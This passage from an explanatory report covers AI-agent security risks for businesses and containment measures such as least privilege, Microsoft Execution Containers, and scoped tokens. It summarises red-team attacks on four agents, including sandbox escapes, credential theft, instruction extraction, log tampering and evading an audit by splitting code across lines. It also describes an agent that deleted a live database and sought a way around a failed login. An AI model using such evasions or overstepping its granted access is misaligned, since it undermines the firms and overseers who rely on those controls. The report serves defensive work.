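These costs change which firms are worth attacking. If an attempt costs $168 and has a 1% chance of success, a criminal breaks even when a success is worth $16,800. Many small businesses have more than that to lose. The calculation excludes the criminal's other costs, and a public version of the model would have safeguards that the tested version lacked.

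AISI lists other conditions that helped the models. A mistake in the network's setup let them start with access to internal systems, though without login credentials. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team or AI responded to alerts. One Windows defence for stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users, unlike most companies' systems.

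The test therefore mainly measures the middle of an attack, after the intruder has reached the internal network. It provides little evidence about breaking in from outside or evading a team that is looking for intruders. A median run that started at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. A firm that monitors its alerts overnight would have many chances to interrupt it, but the firm in the threat model might not learn about it until staff arrived.

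Other conditions may have made the result an underestimate. The models received only a goal, and AISI says better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve their performance. The NCSC's Peter Haigh called the result a significant step up in capability, but said it didn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that on attacks against real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% in the first three categories and also solved none in the highest. AI is therefore quickly getting much better at attacks, but good defences can still stop the strongest models that outsiders have tested.

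### Attacks by criminals since September 2026

Criminals are already using cheaper tools against organisations. According to Martin, the NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Help Net Security reports that CISA had by then responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks in US federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. Neither agency's statement includes a number, so the rate of such attacks is still unknown. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks during 2025 but gave no starting number, so the percentage doesn't help much in estimating the rate.

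The NCSC says that these attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. They exploit weaknesses such as leaked or default passwords, poorly protected interfaces and wrong settings. The tools change the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. For now they also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders who can respond within minutes have a good chance of noticing them.

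In late November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services for more than 48 hours. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, since ordinary scripts are also fast. The government has not identified the tools or methods, and the investigation continues, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

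The department itself took services offline as a precaution. This may well have been the right decision, but a quick response can protect confidentiality while reducing availability, so managers hesitate and the attacker gains time.

### How an agent's credential shortens the path

An attacker who steals an over-broad credential can have almost no need for speed. An intruder who controls the clerk's laptop and wants to change records in the supplier database may first have to find the right server, take over a second account and move through another computer. But if the clerk's agent has stored a token with full access to the database, the intruder can copy the token and use it to get in directly.

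The race formula also applies to moves inside the network. Suppose each move takes an average of 29 minutes, and the firm takes an average of an hour to detect and remove the intruder. The chance of completing one move before removal is 60/(60+29), or about 67%. If the rates are constant, each further move has the same chance, so the chance of completing four is (60/89)⁴, or about 21%. A token that replaces four moves with one therefore more than triples the intruder's chance of success, even if each move still takes 29 minutes.

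The numbers are only illustrative, since real moves differ in difficulty. But the calculation shows that premise 1 also affects premise 5, because an agent's excess access can make a slow attacker fast enough. The PocketOS token is an extreme example, because anyone who found it could delete the live database with one command.

Monitoring may also miss an intruder who uses a valid token. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that recent US guidance on agent incidents does not list tokens and service accounts among the places to monitor, although deployed agents act through them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but the argument fits the earlier cases. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, similarly told Fortune (2026) that safety increasingly depends on what an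 AI is authorized to do and which of its actions need approval.

All this assumes that the token opens systems that the clerk's own saved passwords don't.

### Whether older openings matter more

Most breaches still begin with stolen passwords, deception or unpatched systems, so a firm might reasonably deal with those before worrying about what its agents leave behind.

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of them, making this the most common first step for the first time in the report's 19 years (Verizon, 2026). Stolen credentials were the first step in 13%, but attackers used them at some point in 39%, according to the password-software company Passwork. The 39% figure is more relevant to agents' tokens, which an intruder is likely to use after getting in.

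Mandiant found similar figures in its 2025 investigations. Of the intrusions with a known starting point, 32% began with an exploit and 11% with voice phishing, in which a caller deceives an employee, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handling off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began through one of four familiar routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and remote services.

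According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI. This supports the objection, but it also fits the race formula, in which slower repair helps attackers as much as faster discovery does. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they don't reflect any changes caused by the models and frameworks of 2026.

The statistics record how an attacker got in but not who created the opening, so some errors made by AI agents could already be counted in the familiar categories. A breach counts as credential abuse if a thief uses a key that an agent published, and as exploitation of a vulnerability if the attacker uses an unsafe database query that an agent wrote. An open finance folder wouldn't appear as a starting point, because the attacker reaches it after logging in with someone's password.

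Agents add less to the risk when a firm already has many other openings, such as default passwords and unpatched servers. Suppose a firm has 100 old openings and its agents add 10 more, all equally easy to find. The chance that attackers find one of the agents' openings first is 10 in 110, or about 9%. Removing all ten would increase the average time until the first successful attack by only 10%. A firm with many old openings should fix those first.

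Agents account for a larger share of the openings as a firm fixes its old ones. If it reduces the 100 old openings to 5 and the agents' 10 remain, the agents' share rises to two-thirds. The share also rises if agents create openings faster than people did. The objection is therefore strongest for badly run firms and weakest for careful firms that use agents heavily.

### Whether any breach shows the full chain

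No publicly documented breach appears to confirm the whole argument. Such a breach would have to show that an agent made an error, that the error left a vulnerability in a business system, and that an automated attacker exploited it before anyone fixed it.

No known case shows the full chain, in which an automated attacker exploits an opening left by an agent. The espionage campaign, the Hugging Face break-in and Cathedral's test all involved automated attackers, but the public accounts don't attribute the openings to an agent. At PocketOS, an agent did the damage itself. According to UA.News, the NCSC says the weaknesses that automated attackers have used since September come from technical debt, the shortcuts and postponed repairs that organisations build up over years. Agents leave some of the same kinds of weaknesses, such as wrong settings and leaked keys, which makes the full chain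 plausible.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against the argument. Investigators want to know how an intruder got in and how to remove them, and may have no reason to ask whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code years earlier. Often they couldn't find out, because agents work under employees' accounts and developers don't always declare their use of AI. Automated attacks on this scale are also only a few months old, and detailed breach reports often take longer than that to appear.

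Better records would make such a case easier to recognise. An investigator would need to identify the change that created the opening, when it went live, which agent or person made it, and when the attacker first used it. A thorough investigation normally identifies the change and the attacker's first use of it already, but the record of who made the change has to exist before the breach.

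## Limits on what an agent can reach and do

A business controls what each of its agents can reach, even though it can't prevent all their mistakes or slow down its attackers. Reducing that access weakens premise 1 directly and also limits what an attacker gains by steering an agent.

Limits on an agent's access aim for least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. The rule has no effect unless some mechanism enforces it. Pirch and colleagues apply the rule to an agent's individual tools. A weather tool doesn't need to read private email, and a tool that summarises documents shouldn't send anything over the network unless someone has authorised it.

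### Reference monitors and written instructions

Security engineers call a mechanism that checks every request for access a reference monitor. It has to pass three tests:

1. No request can bypass it.
2. The programs it controls can't alter it.
3. It is small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

An agent can open the payroll folder even if a clerk's standing instructions forbid it, because nothing checks the agent's tool calls against those instructions. If the model requests a payroll file, the software opens it, since the clerk's account has permission. Anyone whose text reaches the prompt can add a contrary instruction, and an agent that can edit its own instruction file can delete the original.

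Nobody can inspect a model and confirm that it will always obey the instruction, either. Testing helps only a little. An agent that obeys in all of 1,000 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, and an attacker will look for wording that the tests didn't include. Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent some accidents, as in the handoff trials by Sun and colleagues.

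A permission enforced by the operating system is much stronger. If the agent's account can't open the payroll folder, the kernel blocks every attempt, whatever the model has read. The kernel is too large for anyone to verify completely, but people have been testing and repairing it for decades.

Restrictions enforced by software around an agent may leave gaps. IronClaw, an open-source agent designed for security, runs some of its tools in a restricted environment where they can reach only a workspace and approved web addresses. According to Pirch and colleagues, these limits apply to tools that IronClaw calls directly, but not to those it reaches through an MCP server, a common type of connector for outside tools.

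### Attacks on four agents

In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues reported attacks on IronClaw and three similar agents: OpenClaw, the small and simple Nanobot, and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. The attackers could send an agent messages or supply a skill (an add-on containing instructions and sometimes tools), but they had no direct access to the machine.

The researchers reset each agent's virtual machine before every test. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded whether an attack changed a file or contacted a server, so the results didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows the results for 16 attacks, five of which were attempts to get past a sandbox.

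| Agent | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable | Sandbox attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five sandbox attacks worked on it. Among other things, the attackers overwrote its code and stole stored credentials. The three agents with sandboxes blocked 13 of 15 such attacks, which is good evidence that limits outside the model work where they apply. Small mistakes let the other two attacks through. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's standing instructions.

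Two attacks worked on all four agents, none of which had any protection against them. Attackers could read other users' conversations and make the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. A company that shares one such agent between departments could therefore expose the payroll team's conversations to everyone else who uses it.

The counts aren't probabilities, because the researchers chose attacks that would test particular protections. Most tests used one open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most still worked, though some needed new wording and one failed on GPT-5.5. The agents were only months old when tested and have probably changed a lot since.

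### The website task

A company can combine several limits. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, has a useful example for comparing them, in which a coding agent has to update a website. The agent must edit the repository and run the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the live server's configuration but shouldn't change it. Without an enforced limit, the agent might decide that changing the server is the quickest way to finish, and break the live site.

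A least-privilege policy for this job is short:

| Resource | Permission |
|---|---|
| Website repository | Read and write |
| Build and test tools | Run |
| Server configuration | Read |
| Everything else, including the developer's mail and keys | None |

Even this policy can grant more access than it seems to. Server configurations sometimes contain database passwords, which an agent with permission to read the configuration can also read. The firm should move these passwords elsewhere before granting that permission. If a deployment pipeline automatically publishes whatever enters the repository, an agent with permission to edit files there can also change the live site.

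### A separate identity for the agent

If the agent has its own account, the company can apply this policy without changing the developer's permissions. Logs record the agent's actions under its own name, and security staff can suspend the agent while the developer keeps working.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes sessions that work this way, much like the earlier agent workspace. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a lighter arrangement, in which a coding agent stays in the developer's session and Windows can tag the agent's processes. The tags help an investigator tell the agent's actions from the developer's, but they don't remove any authority the agent inherits from the developer.

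A separate account doesn't remove any permissions if an administrator copies the developer's permissions to it, which may be the easiest way to get the agent working. The website agent could then still change the server, though the log would show that the agent had done it. Separate accounts also create work. Someone has to review each one and delete it when the company stops using the agent, because an attacker could use an abandoned account that still has valid permissions.

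### File and network limits

Limits on file access prevent the most damage in the website case. They stop the agent from changing the server configuration or accessing the developer's other files, whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker is directing it.

Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, measured how much of its available access an agent uses. They ran Agent S3 on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and recorded its system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The computer had more than 400 kinds of system call and over 100,000 files, but the agent used only roughly a quarter of the kinds of call and a far smaller share of the files.

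This supports premise 1, at least for a test computer. But that quarter is still about 100 of the 400 kinds of system call, and it must include those for opening and changing files, which are enough to do serious harm. Blocking the other 300 would mainly make it harder to escape from a sandbox through a kernel flaw. Limits on file access do much more to protect business data.

People doing the same tasks also used only a small part of what the computer made available to them. The excess access therefore comes largely from how desktop systems grant permissions, and agents inherit it.

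Network limits restrict where an agent can send data. If the website agent finds a password in the server configuration, a list of approved destinations can stop it from sending the password to an attacker's server. In the four-agent study, only NemoClaw prevented the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages.

NemoClaw still sent messages to strangers, presumably because its chat service was an approved destination. Similarly, the website agent must be able to reach the site that hosts its code, but an attacker might get it to publish the password there in a public project. Pirch and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting which accounts an agent can contact and which functions of a service it can use. Someone has to keep these limits up to date, and outdated ones will sometimes block legitimate work.

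### Credentials for one task

The website agent needs a credential to save its changes to the code-hosting site. A developer might give it an existing token that works for every repository and never expires. A safer token would work only for the website's repository and expire after an hour.

Early expiry protects mainly against forgotten tokens. If the token the PocketOS agent found had already expired, the agent could not have used it to delete the database.

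Expiry is less useful against an intruder who is already active. Someone who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has, on average, half an hour left to use it, which is about how long criminals in CrowdStrike's data took on average to spread to a second computer. The token's limit to one repository matters more here because it applies as soon as the token is stolen.

A company can also keep the token away from the agent. A separate program receives the agent's request, checks it and adds the token before passing it on. NemoClaw keeps credentials out of the agent's direct reach, and an attempt to steal them failed. An attacker who steers the agent can still use the token through the agent, as in any confused-deputy attack, but can't copy it for later use.

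These arrangements depend on a service that issues or stores the credentials, and that service becomes a valuable target. Narrow tokens also cause interruptions. If the website agent needs to change a shared library in another repository, it must stop until someone grants it access.

### Approval before irreversible actions

A list of permissions can't determine whether a new version of a website is good enough for an agent to publish. A person can check before the agent does something hard to reverse, such as publishing, deleting, paying or writing to a customer.

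Requiring a person's approval works only if the person reads the request. People who see too many requests start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit this fatigue, and compare it to the way people grant phone apps overly broad permissions. They don't measure how common it is.

A high approval rate would not prove that employees are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful employee approves 99.9% of them, almost the same share as an employee who approves every request without reading it. To tell the two apart, a company could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reader should refuse, and count how many employees approve it.

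The number of approval requests probably matters a lot. Suppose a developer can read 20 carefully each day and approves the rest unread. If the agent makes 20 requests and one is harmful, the developer will read it. If the agent makes 200 and the harmful one is equally likely to be any of them, the developer has a 10% chance of reading it. File and network limits help because an agent that can't reach anything sensitive can work longer without asking. The website agent could edit and test freely in its repository, then ask once before publishing.

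The request should also show exactly what will change and whether anyone can undo it. Even then, the developer may miss one unsafe line among 500. Supervision under Meta's Rule of Two therefore depends on the person's attention. A second AI model doesn't get tired, but nobody can verify that it will always refuse a harmful request.

### Logs the agent can't edit

A log can reveal harm sooner, though it can't prevent it. If the website agent tries to change the server and is refused, the record of that attempt might lead the developer to a planted instruction in the project's documentation. The log also shows which files need repair.

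An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of what it did, either by mistake or because an attacker tells it to. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the logs of three of the four agents they tested. OpenClaw's security audit searches skills for `eval`, a command that runs text as code. The audit recognised the command only if its parentheses were on the same line, so an attacker could evade it by splitting the command across lines, which is still valid code.

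It is safer to let the agent's software add log entries but not change or delete old ones, or to send each entry to another computer immediately. The tamper-proof record missing in the Ring-0 study would serve this purpose. But complete logs may contain the payroll records and passwords the company is trying to protect, so it has to restrict who can read them. Somebody also has to check the alerts, and a small firm may have nobody to do that at night.

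### Backups under other credentials

A backup gives little protection against an agent that can delete it. A different account should create the backups, and the agent's account should have no authority over them. The website repository keeps earlier versions of its files, which makes most mistakes easy to reverse, provided the agent can't delete that history. The live database needs its own backups.

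Backups restore lost or altered data, but they can't undo the theft of a customer list. They also fail if an error goes unnoticed for too long. If a firm keeps nightly copies for 30 days and discovers a false record 60 days after it was entered, every copy contains it.

Huang and colleagues built TClone to make mistakes easier to undo. It lets an agent work in a separate copy of the whole desktop, including open programs, while the user keeps the original. The software discards the copy if the attempt fails. If it succeeds, the user can get the results back, and the system can require approval first.

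Making such copies used to be slow. In the researchers' tests, tasks took about half as long with TClone as with KVM, Linux's system for virtual machines, and two-thirds as long as with CRIU, which saves and restores running programs. TClone is still a research system that needs a modified Linux kernel. It also can't unsend an email or cancel a payment, so an agent in a disposable desktop still needs network limits.

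### Microsoft Execution Containers

Few businesses could build all these limits themselves. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) provides file and network limits that agent developers can add to their products. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on 7 October.

The developer or an IT administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations the agent may use. The operating system enforces the policy, and the agent can't change it. For the website task, MXC should block a change to the server configuration whether it comes from the model, an add-on or generated code.

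There are four types of container, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*:

- A process container restricts a program within the user's own session. It is the lightest type and suits most coding agents.
- A session container runs the agent in its own Windows session, so that it can work for hours without interfering with the user.
- A WSL container runs Linux tools on Windows.
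- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that uses the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the computer. This type is still experimental.

Microsoft is developing micro-VMs partly because AI models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. A process container shares the computer's kernel, so a kernel flaw might let the agent escape. Companies that want still more separation can run an agent on a disposable PC in Microsoft's cloud, which keeps it off the employee's computer.

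The hardest part may be working out what the policy should allow. MXC can block forbidden actions, block and record them, or record them but let them through. The last mode is useful for finding out what an agent uses, but if an administrator turned its report into a policy, the policy would also authorise the agent's mistakes. For example, if the website agent changed the server during the trial, the report would list that change alongside the agent's legitimate work.

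For now, the limits depend largely on the agent's developer. Clubic reports that administrators will later be able to impose their own restrictions on process containers through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company devices. A link with Entra, Microsoft's identity service, is also planned and will help distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's.

Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) points out that each company still has to set the rules, such as whether a finance agent may combine customers' spreadsheets. Some agents may also escape the rules because the company doesn't know the agents exist. Exame cites a PagerDuty survey of 1,250 professionals at large companies, in which 66% had used AI tools against company policy.

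MXC supports GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and Nvidia's OpenShell. Support for Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast is planned. According to Clubic, Windows doesn't apply the protection automatically to every agent. Even in the GitHub Copilot app, the user has to enable a setting called "Sandbox new sessions", according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. MXC makes it easier to limit an agent's access, but the default access doesn't change until someone uses MXC.

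It is also unclear how well MXC withstands attack. In June, Microsoft warned on the project's page that nobody should yet treat any of its configurations as a security boundary. Some policies allowed too much, and the Windows version couldn't yet filter network traffic by destination. Microsoft said it would correct those policies before a wider release. The October release suggests that it did, but independent attacks like those on the four agents would be better evidence.

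IlSoftware.it suggests a simple check in which a company creates a test folder without confidential files, asks the agent to write a report there, and then asks it to open a test file that the policy should put out of reach. The check passes only if the operating system blocks the attempt. If the model declines to try, the container hasn't been tested.

### Containment on macOS and Linux

The same MXC policy file can work on Windows, macOS and Linux, but each system enforces it differently. On Windows, a process container relies on AppContainer, which runs a program with very few permissions. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, which checks the program's requests against a list of rules. On Linux, it uses Bubblewrap, which limits which parts of the computer the program can see. Origin counted ten containment mechanisms across the three systems in the preview's source code.

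The results should be similar for the website agent. Bubblewrap could make the server configuration available as a read-only file and leave the developer's mail folder out of the agent's view. Under Seatbelt, the mail folder would still exist, but the agent couldn't open it.

Session containers are available only on Windows, so a company that wants a separate desktop and account for an agent on macOS or Linux has to set them up another way. Reports of blocked actions are available only for process containers on Windows, so working out a suitable policy may take longer on the other systems.

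In the June preview, Microsoft considered the basic containers stable on Windows and Linux but experimental on macOS. The macOS version also couldn't send an agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that can inspect or block it. Some of these gaps may have closed since then, but a company whose developers use different systems would have to repeat the test on each one rather than assume that one policy protects them all equally.

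### Whether limits make agents useless

An agent that can't open a file it needs can't finish its job, and much of an agent's value comes from handling situations nobody planned for. Businesses that follow the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks give up much of that value, which many won't accept.

A narrower policy disrupts an agent's work more if the agent often needs something unusual. Suppose a company watches an agent complete 100 tasks and then allows only the files it used. A file needed in 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of being left out. After 300 tasks the chance is about 5%, but there may be many such files, so the agent will occasionally get stuck.

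If the agent does 50 tasks a day and lacks the access it needs for one of them, somebody has to review one access request. That seems reasonable if it keeps the agent out of everything else. If the agent lacks access for 20 of them, employees will probably switch off the limits or grant permanent access each time, and after a few months the agent will have broad permissions again.

A blocked agent may also look for a way around the limit, as the PocketOS agent did when its login failed. A narrow policy therefore works badly if the agent can still reach a powerful token, so file limits, network limits and credentials have to be consistent with one another.

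The objection is strongest for a general assistant that handles whatever arrives in an employee's mailbox. No one can list in advance the files it will need, and it reads text from strangers all day. The website agent has a well-defined job, and its policy blocks almost nothing it needs. Businesses can get much of the benefit of agents from jobs like this one.

### Harm inside the permitted area

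The website agent can obey every limit and still write a login page that lets attackers in, because a file limit controls which files the agent changes but not whether the changes are good. IlSoftware.it similarly points out that containment doesn't by itself protect the confidentiality of data the agent is allowed to read.

This objection is right, and it affects how much containment can reduce the likelihood of a breach. In the earlier example, a firm had thirty open vulnerabilities and about a 26% chance that an attacker would exploit at least one. If twelve of them were in places the agents did not need to access, containment would leave eighteen and reduce the chance to about 17%. If only three were, the chance would fall to 24%. There seem to be no published measurements of the share of vulnerabilities that containment would remove, and it probably varies a lot between coding agents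 and office agents.

The container also stops protecting the firm once the agent's code is in use. It restricts the agent at work, but the login page the agent wrote later runs on the live server with the website's permissions. If the website can read the whole customer database, an attacker who gets through the login page may be able to read it too. The website therefore needs least privilege as well, for example a database account that can read only the tables it displays.

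The agent's work therefore still needs tests and human review. Limits make that review easier because they leave fewer places where an error could be. After the contained task, a careful reviewer can concentrate on the repository, whereas after an unrestricted one they would also have to check the server, the developer's other projects and every service the agent could reach.
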